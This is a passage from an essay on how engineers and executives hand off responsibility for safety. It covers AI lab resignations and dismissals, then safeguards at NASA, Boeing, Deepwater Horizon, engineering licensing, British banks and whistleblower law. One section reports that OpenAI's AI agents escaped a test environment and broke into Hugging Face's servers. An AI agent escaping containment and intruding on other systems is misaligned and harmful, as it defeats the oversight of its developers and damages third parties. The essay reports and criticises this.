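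Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him on how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions" and on "pressures to set aside what matters most". By saying "our", he included himself, which most people who leave AI labs do not do. But he did not connect the pressures to revenue, a release or a manager.

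In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma later explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before "a period of quiet", and had not expected so many readers. A farewell to colleagues doesn't need to contain evidence, so we can infer very little from the letter's vagueness about how serious the pressures were.

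Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, had a much clearer objection. She resigned the same month because of the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* quotes her "deep reservations" about the potential for manipulating users. According to AI for the rest of us' *Time To Resign?*, she was concerned that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda, though she did not call advertising itself immoral.

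This is the closest of the resignations to the invented case. How to pay for a product is plainly a business matter, but Hitzig saw a danger to users in the answer. She had once believed she could help the people building AI "get ahead of the problems it would create", but slowly realised that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. That is different from a manager taking a question away from her.

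Hitzig's slow realisation partly fits Rees and colleagues' theory that ethical fading wears off when people leave. But OpenAI had also just changed its business, so she may have been responding to new facts. Leike's long disagreement fits the theory poorly.

KFGO also reported that in the same week OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". These statements don't establish whether her objection contributed to the firing.

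### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself.

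Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

If he is right about OpenAI, its staff resemble the data scientists who told Nahar and colleagues that their projects raised no concerns. The people he describes at Anthropic are harder to classify. They see the danger but think the outcome is safest if they build the technology themselves, which is neither fading nor displacement. Bandura's theory does cover this, since one way to make an act look acceptable is to compare it with something worse. But the comparison may also be correct, because a careful lab that stopped might make the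 world more dangerous if a careless rival would build the same system a month later.

Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Thompson's reply to the engineer who says someone else would have closed the ticket also applies to that argument.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". His claim that Anthropic was not acting responsibly is consistent with this if he considers the race itself irresponsible, however many tests a lab runs. His warning about cutting corners is a forecast about incentives rather than a report of a leader overruling an engineer.

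His admission also makes him more believable, because someone who wanted only to damage Anthropic would not have volunteered it. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised it too.

However, four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, and paddo notes that critics say it was six weeks. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he may also have seen few of the arguments about whether to release them.

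In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged Coxon sincere, although Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting. But Lambert thinks many staff at the labs are out of touch, work with a "religious energy", and overestimate how quickly AI will improve itself. He suggests that a lab can exaggerate a danger, whereas most theories of ethical fading concern workplaces that hide one. His suggestion agrees with Palazzo and colleagues' point that an ethical frame can become too rigid.

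Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to The Philadelphia Inquirer for its article *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Huamani (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

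Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Coxon by telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him", though he wanted to slow development, not halt it. Paddo objected that agreeing had no consequences for Amodei. It may have some later, because by Thompson's criteria, a leader who has publicly accepted that a danger is real can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

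### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three, and the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

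OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. On 9 October it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

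Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. In it, they addressed three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to The Information, which had run an article about the company's ability to monitor its new models, and said they had kept to the working norms of the time.

| | The conduct in question | The researchers' explanation |
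|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email to an executive | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | Working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Senior staff knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

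The reasons for dismissing Korbak and Wang are the ones they say OpenAI gave them, and Korbak says he was told only verbally. The row on Balesni describes the work he defended in the letter, not an accusation that OpenAI has confirmed.

Wang accepts that she opened the email, and the other two accept that they worked closely with outsiders, but they disagree with OpenAI about whether any of this broke the rules. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said its policies were "clear". Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Dated copies of the policies and messages would largely settle this.

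A commercial motive is harder to establish. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its "near-term interests" as a corporation, but the joint letter doesn't accuse the company of that. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to enforce confidentiality, or it may have used confidentiality as a pretext to remove people who were slowing it down. Neither side has published enough to show which.

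None of the three appears to have handed off responsibility for safety. After losing their jobs, they asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company and to stop any development that would make models harder to monitor. Their colleagues' reactions are more relevant to whether engineers hand off responsibility. Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made people afraid to speak, and Wang warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why".

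The three no longer work at OpenAI, so they can't observe this directly. But the risk doesn't depend on their account being true. If OpenAI had excellent reasons that its staff don't know, a cautious employee may still conclude that it is safer not to call METR. At first the employee would stay silent out of fear, but after enough months they could come to believe that dealing with outside evaluators is somebody else's job.

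### What the statements have in common

| | Pressure named | Who is said to have decided | The writer's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Products ahead of safety | OpenAI's leaders | Had long disagreed with them |
| Adler, 2025 | A race between labs | Nobody in particular | Had led safety research |
| Sharma, 2026 | Unspecified pressures | Nobody in particular | Includes himself in "our values" |
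| Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising | OpenAI | Had hoped to prevent problems from inside |
| Coxon, 2026 | A race between labs | Both companies | Had done pretraining research |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | None in the letter; corporate interests in Balesni's post | OpenAI, on their dismissal | Say they did their jobs within the rules |

These people wrote for different reasons, but most describe some pressure to put other things ahead of safety. That is fairly good evidence that the pressure exists, especially as several gave up money or a career to say so. It is weaker evidence than six independent observations would be, because the writers read one another's posts, move in the same circles and in some cases worked at the same company.

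When people who left AI labs blame the race between labs, they often don't say who made the decision, which leaves nobody to argue with or name in a risk register. They may be right about the race, since competition can push every lab to a speed that none would choose alone. But someone at each lab still approves the next training run, and blaming the race can hide that person as effectively as "Risk accepted by product" does.

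The writers also say much less about their own responsibility than about their employers'. Coxon's work made models more capable, so he contributed to the race he witnessed. None of these people describes raising a specific danger and then deciding it was a manager's responsibility, but resignation letters, like accident files, are unlikely to include such an account.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

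People who leave a lab over safety still see safety as their concern. They can describe the pressure inside the lab, but they are a poor sample of how people respond to it. Suppose 10 of a lab's 1,000 researchers resign publicly over safety. Their resignation letters could be exactly the same whether 50 or 900 of the remaining 990 have handed off responsibility for safety.

Coxon's resignation produced some better evidence, because current employees answered him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

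Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also supported much of Coxon's account, speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan reported that Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

These replies count strongly against fading as a general explanation for why lab staff carry on. Hubinger and Marks plainly see the moral question, and they discuss it in more alarming terms than most critics. Hubinger's "we" also suggests that he sees the missing plan as partly his own problem. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger accepted the argument for staying in the race, while Coxon no longer did.

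But Hubinger and Marks are also unusual, because they work on safety, hold senior positions, and chose to post. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure it's a majority. A product manager, or an engineer who builds data pipelines and has never posted about extinction, might think about responsibility quite differently.

A person can also see a danger clearly and still leave responsibility for it to others. As with the worse test result in the invented case, one could ask Hubinger what he would do if his estimate rose from 10% to 20%. An employee who has left the matter to the company, or to the race, may reach the same conclusion at 20% as at 10%.

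Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan reports that on 28 August, shortly before he published this, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This doesn't strictly contradict his statement, because "much longer" leaves room for one more model. But a limit without a date can keep moving to allow another, as NASA's tolerance for O-ring damage did.

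### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan put the total at over 1,300 by September. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories at OpenAI. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune (2026).

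The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for anybody to slow down now.

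One can read the statement as responsible deference. Like Florman, the signatories want governments to be able to decide how much risk to accept. They raised the concern openly, under their own names, with people who had the authority to act.

The people at the top may also be handing off responsibility. An engineer who says the pace isn't theirs to decide is usually right. That is less true of a chief executive, who can decide it for at least one company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that no lab can slow down alone without losing too much. But OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic also paused some of its work. A lab can evidently stop for a while without losing everything, although it would lose much less in a pause of several weeks than in one of several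 years.

People in Falk and Szech's mouse experiment could have made a similar excuse, since refusing alone would have changed little. Unlike them, the labs can talk to one another and change the rules. It is reasonable for people who can't act alone to ask for such a change, as long as they also do what they can in the meantime.

The list of signatories might also provide evidence about those who didn't sign. Employees usually have reason to fear retaliation for a public protest, but Anthropic's staff could see their chief executive's name on this one. Fear is therefore a less likely reason for not signing there than it would be if the letter accused management. The non-signers may have disagreed, disliked petitions, not heard about it in time, or thought the pace of AI was for other people to decide. A short anonymous survey could distinguish these reasons, and it would reach the employees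 whose views resignation letters don't cover.

### Whether resignation letters are job applications

The journalist Jacob Silverman has claimed that resignation letters from AI labs serve as job applications. This is plausible, because a public warning shows future employers that the writer is principled, well informed and important enough to have been present when decisions were made. Some nonprofits, research institutes and rival labs want to hire such people.

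What they did next gives the charge some support. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, but he was a prominent researcher who could have found that job without criticising anyone. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and Sharma wanted a period of quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not choose to leave, and wrote that they would rather not have been "thrown into the spotlight". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify to the City Council in October at its speaker's request, which suggests that a person can gain a public role without applying for one.

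The money people gave up is a better test of their motives than the jobs they took later. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement though he expected to lose his equity, and Coxon left before his had vested. A person who only wanted a new job could have waited two months, collected the shares and then written the same posts. But a sacrifice also makes a letter more impressive, so it doesn't rule out ambition.

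A person can be both sincere and ambitious. Silverman's charge matters most for the parts of a letter that readers can't check, such as how long the writer had been troubled and how hard they had argued, because a writer who wants to be hired has a reason to exaggerate them. It matters less for claims that other people can confirm or deny. For example, Hubinger and Marks, who had no resignation to publicize, supported Coxon's claim about what staff believe.

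### Quitting and staying

Quitting can also be a way for an engineer to hand off responsibility. The release will still happen, but someone else will do the work, and the engineer can feel that it no longer has anything to do with them. Forlini (2026) made a mild version of this criticism of Coxon, complaining that he had frightened people without telling them what to do about it. That isn't quite fair, since he had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities and had urged other researchers to demand different conditions. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who leaves what they think people should do.

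Suppose the engineer in the invented case resigns over the deleted backups. The entry in the risk register is still "Risk accepted by product." When the next build fails in 30 of 200 runs, the only person who would have recognised the change has gone, and a successor may accept the old entry without question. The engineer takes no part in later releases but is still responsible for the bare entry they wrote, and resigning may have made the customers less safe.

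A resignation does more good if the engineer first corrects the entry, explains the failure rate to whoever takes over, and sends the objection to someone who can act on it. Confidentiality limits what the engineer can say in public, but it doesn't prevent a proper handover inside the lab. Kokotajlo and Saunders kept working on the problem after leaving, by writing to a legislator. They may have had to leave to do this, since an employee can seldom tell a state senator that the company is arguing in bad faith.

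Engineers who stay at a lab may excuse it by saying that a less careful person would take their place. This is sometimes a good argument, since if Hubinger left Anthropic, his successor might well be worse at alignment research. But almost anyone can say it about almost any job, and the people saying it are often well paid. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, with Anthropic's valuation possibly approaching $2 trillion, so many of their employees stood to gain a lot of money by staying.

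An engineer who stays to have influence should be able to point to something they have changed, such as a test the lab would otherwise have dropped. Before the next release, they could also write down which result would make them refuse to work on it. They will need that note if the failure rate rises gradually. A jump from 1.5% to 15% might seem an obvious reason to refuse, but the same rise over ten releases will seem less obvious.

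## Safeguards in aerospace, oil, engineering licensing and banking

An engineer who writes down in advance which result would make them refuse still relies on their own resolve. Aerospace, oil drilling, construction and banking have tried to create firmer safeguards, usually after a disaster, by changing who decides, who signs or who benefits from speaking up.

| Safeguard | What it changes | What it should prevent in a handoff |
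|---|---|---|
| Technical authority | An engineering office outside the project controls safety requirements and exceptions to them | Project managers taking over the decision right |
| Delegated certification | Some of a manufacturer's employees issue approvals for the regulator | Company managers taking over the decision right |
| Stop-work authority | Any worker may halt a job | A concern that goes nowhere because the worker can't act on it |
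| Engineer's seal | A named engineer answers personally for a design | The engineer ceasing to own the outcome |
| Senior Managers Regime | A named executive answers personally for an area | A leader deciding without being accountable |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Reporting costs less, or pays | An objection that nobody takes higher |

### Technical authority at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. During launch, foam from its fuel tank had struck and damaged the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticised NASA for inverting the burden of proof, as Lund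 said he and his colleagues had done before the Challenger launch.

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission asked NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and no ties to the programs it oversaw. NASA opened an office in 1986 but didn't give it that authority. Safety staff across the agency still depended on those programs for money, so a program's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official in Houston held safety roles for the space center, the shuttle program and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

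The board's figures show how risks accumulated through waivers, which let a program fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,160 entries much like "Risk accepted by product", had not been reviewed in ten years.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to FlightGlobal's Warwick. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which might have mattered before Challenger, when the booster project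 never classed O-ring erosion as one.

NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Under rules from 2008, described in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project must follow their direction on the requirements they set, though its manager can ask more senior people to review that direction. Staff can also lodge a formal dissent if they think a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to settle. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can go as far as the administrator.

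When people's lives are at stake, NASA's program rules require the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager to formally accept it, and the people who will bear it, or their representative, to consent. This partly answers Florman's objection that engineers have no special authority over how much risk others should run. The invented lab's customers have no such representative.

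A NASA manager can still call a launch date a management decision, but that doesn't give the manager control over the waiver. The 2006 dispute over Discovery showed that nobody can veto NASA's administrator, but he did have to overrule his officials openly.

NASA's engineers had more influence in August 2024, when they couldn't predict how the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule would behave. Boeing believed the capsule could safely bring its two astronauts home from the space station. NASA sent it back empty, and it landed safely. The astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but NASA did not know that when it decided.

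SpaceRef reported that the task group checking NASA's reforms after Columbia thought they met the intent of the board's management recommendations, because the shuttle program no longer directly controlled technical requirements. It is harder to show that the reforms made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but it had lost only 2 crews in its first 113 flights. At that rate, 22 flights in a row would succeed about 68% of the time without any reform.

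### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs, inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. Boeing has a unit of more than 1,000 people for this. While doing the FAA's work, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them. If the engineer in the invented case held such a position, the product manager could not take over the approval but could still make the engineer's job difficult.

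In 2021 the FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million for setting up its unit improperly and putting "undue pressure" on members to speed up approvals, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). Congress had already responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under this law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work can face a personal fine. Members must report interference to the company, which must investigate and tell the FAA. The FAA also can't let a company approve its own choice of members.

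The law defines interference narrowly. It covers conflicting duties and "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. A manager who politely says that the release date is a business decision has probably not interfered.

The 2020 law also created a panel of experts to examine safety culture at manufacturers with such units, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. It published 27 findings in 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by separating the unit from its design engineers. But retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings, and some members of the unit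 reported being reassigned without having asked.

Boeing also had an online portal, Speak Up, for reporting concerns, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. The manager who set an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report.

The panel found that Boeing had detailed procedures for evaluating the safety of product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety. A decision classed as commercial could therefore miss the safety review even if no manager had dismissed a concern. The panel recommended that Boeing write the missing procedures.

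A regulator can still overrule an engineer who holds its authority. FAA staff told the review panel that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members, and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

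The reporting duty has worked slowly. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. The FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing had begun notifying the FAA within 7 days instead of almost 6 months, but it still left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations.

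The FAA took back the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. One benefit was that FAA inspectors required appointments. Previously, Boeing could present an aircraft to a unit member at any time, which sometimes left too little time for a proper inspection before delivery.

In August 2023, FAA managers asked to return this authority to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that quality was improving, but when the inspector general analyzed that official's data, the number of problems per inspection had risen by almost three since December 2020. The managers who supported the request also didn't know about the open allegations of pressure. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024. In a Boeing survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed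 that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Majority Staff Background Memo* (2024).

Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for some aircraft in September 2025 and for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026. In between, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates on alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) said their inspections had comparable findings. This was a sensible test, because members of Boeing's unit who gave in to pressure should have found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors. But Boeing's managers knew about the comparison and had good reason not to pressure the unit until it ended.

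### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and ignited. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The drilling crew worked for Transocean, which owned the rig, and any of them could have stopped work they thought was unsafe. In principle, this authority prevents a handoff early, since a worker with a concern doesn't need a manager to agree, but nobody stopped the job in time.

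The crew was closing the well so that BP could return to it later. They tested the cement at the bottom by reducing the pressure in the well and watching for it to rise again, which would mean oil or gas was getting in. It rose repeatedly, reaching about 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. But when they opened a smaller pipe connected to the well, nothing flowed out. A member of the drilling crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect" of the heavy fluid above, an explanation experts later rejected. Transocean's crew and BP's representatives on the rig decided the well had passed.

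BP's own investigators concluded that both companies had been wrong to accept the test, according to Safety+Health's *BP releases Deepwater Horizon inspection report*. Accepting it was a large part of why nobody used the authority to stop work. People stop a job when they believe it's dangerous, and an experienced colleague had given them a reason to think it wasn't. Neither company had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, so nobody could point to a rule that the well had failed to meet.

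The crew also had reason to think the judgement belonged to someone else. According to BTW Media, the court in the later lawsuit quoted testimony that BP's well-site leader had the final decision on the test. A worker with doubts might have assumed BP had resolved them. The rig was sending data to shore, but the National Academies found that apparently nobody in authority onshore was required to examine the results before work continued.

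Cost and fear may also have contributed. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and each extra day cost BP roughly $1 million. In a survey of Transocean crews shortly before the blowout, 46% of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. No worker is known to have recognised the danger that evening and kept quiet out of fear, but the people most likely to know whether this happened died.

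In 2014 the court assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. BP had the final say over the test, but that didn't excuse Transocean, whose crew had helped to misread it.

NASA made a similar promise before the loss of Columbia. In its first briefings to the accident board, it described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble. The board found that this "did not reflect reality" and that managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs.

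A right to stop work probably helps most with dangers that everyone recognises, such as a colleague working at height without a harness. It is less useful for a pressure reading with two possible explanations, or for 3 failures in 200 runs. In those cases it would help more if work stopped automatically at an agreed limit and people had to justify restarting it. A tester at the invented lab could then point to the limit without having to accuse the product manager of being reckless.

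### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer accepts responsibility for the plans for a bridge or a public building by putting a personal seal on them. A state board can take away the licence of an engineer who seals careless work. Of the safeguards in this section, this one is aimed most directly at engineers who disclaim responsibility for an outcome.

Missouri's board enforced it after two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, the walkways hung one above the other from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections supporting the upper walkway. The original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength that the building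 code required, and the change reduced that to about 30%.

Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the plans, and his firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without properly checking the connections. Gillum and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The courts rejected this and ruled that Gillum could not pass on the responsibility that came with his seal. Both men lost their Missouri licences. The firm had asked for a representative on the building site, but the owner, much like the client in the NSPE case, would not pay for one.

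Gillum used his seal at the Hyatt without making the checks it stood for, so it didn't save anyone, but it did prevent him from disclaiming responsibility afterwards. It is harder to know how often the threat of losing a licence makes other engineers check a drawing they would otherwise have skipped. A 2015 White House review found that most studies of occupational licensing showed no improvement in quality or safety, but few of them concerned engineers.

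Most American engineers don't need a seal. Many states exempt people who design products as employees of a manufacturer, so a company can sell a car or an aircraft without any engineer risking a licence over it. The engineers who work most closely with product managers therefore usually have no licence to cite when they refuse to approve something. Manufacturers can reasonably reply that regulators and courts already hold the company liable, and that no single person could vouch for an entire airliner.

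States can narrow the exemption. In September 2018, high-pressure gas flooded the lines under three towns in Massachusetts, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. The gas company's plan for replacing a pipe had not accounted for the sensors that controlled the pressure, and no licensed engineer had reviewed it. Federal investigators urged states to end the exemption for utilities, and Massachusetts did so within months.

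Software engineers have shown little interest in being licensed. The national council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. Under it, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in an area the statement covers, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

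Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped the plan before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they did not. Managers and their lawyers had objected that the original version presumed guilt. That version would have given managers a stronger reason to keep good records.

The regime requires every decision to have an owner. "Risk accepted by product" would not meet that requirement, because a department can't hold a statement of responsibilities.

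The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, is the closest to a software release. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which immediately malfunctioned. Up to 1.9 million people had trouble reaching their money. The contractor that built and ran the system had assured Abarca that it was ready, and he relied on those assurances. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, did not accept that they were enough. In 2023 it fined him £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the contractor.

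Abarca's fine supports the argument that a named executive has to ask for the facts. But the regime was already in force when he evidently failed to ask for enough of them. Other executives may have asked more questions since the fine, but nobody has measured this.

When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that it was improving individual behaviour. But banks have a reason to please their regulator, and the survey had no comparison group. In the latest review, firms again thought the regime broadly effective, but also unnecessarily burdensome, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). The complaint makes their support more believable, but their support still isn't evidence that fewer customers came to harm.

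On 22 April 2026 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees firms' conduct, published a first set of changes to reduce the regime's burden, covering matters such as criminal record checks and statements of responsibilities. Most took effect two days later, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the government and both regulators aim to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability, but the rest of the reduction needs new legislation.

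The planned law would remove the Certification Regime, including its yearly recertification, from primary legislation, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026). The regime makes firms vouch for less senior staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The regulators could replace it with something lighter. If they replace it with very little, the overall system will focus more on people at the top, and the staff most likely to notice a fault will have fewer formal duties.

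### Protecting and paying people who report

Whistleblowing laws come into play when every internal safeguard has failed. They are meant to get an objection to someone outside the company's control.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. But among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Dyck and colleagues concluded that it was surprising anyone reported fraud at all.

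Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money recovered, and this applies to much of health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. But health care also differs from those industries in other ways, and the study could include only frauds that somebody had exposed.

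Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found better evidence on how the financial cost of being fired affects safety complaints. Workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made being fired less ruinous. The states had not raised benefits to encourage complaints, so the rise in complaints is easier to attribute to a reduced fear of losing a job. This suggests that some silence in other workplaces comes from fear, not from workers having handed off responsibility.

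Rewards can also backfire. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) asked people how they would respond to wrongdoing at work under different laws, and found that a small payment could make some of them less willing to report it than no payment would. A modest reward may lead people to treat reporting as a transaction that isn't worth the money, rather than as a duty. Similarly, Tenbrunsel and Messick found that weak penalties produced less cooperation than none.

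At least one engineer has received a large award under such a law. Kim Gwang-ho, who worked on quality at Hyundai, told American regulators in 2016 that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him. In 2021 the regulators paid him more than $24 million, a share of the penalties they had collected from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia.

Unusually, rewards can work even on people who no longer feel responsible. An engineer who thinks the deleted backups are the product team's problem might still report the deletion for money. But rewards are generally paid only when someone has broken a law and there is a fine to share, and the invented lab may have broken no law. Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the main financial whistleblowing law cover only people who report to the regulator.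 Someone who tells only their manager has to rely on other laws, and can be less protected as a result.

### One accountable executive or an engineers' veto

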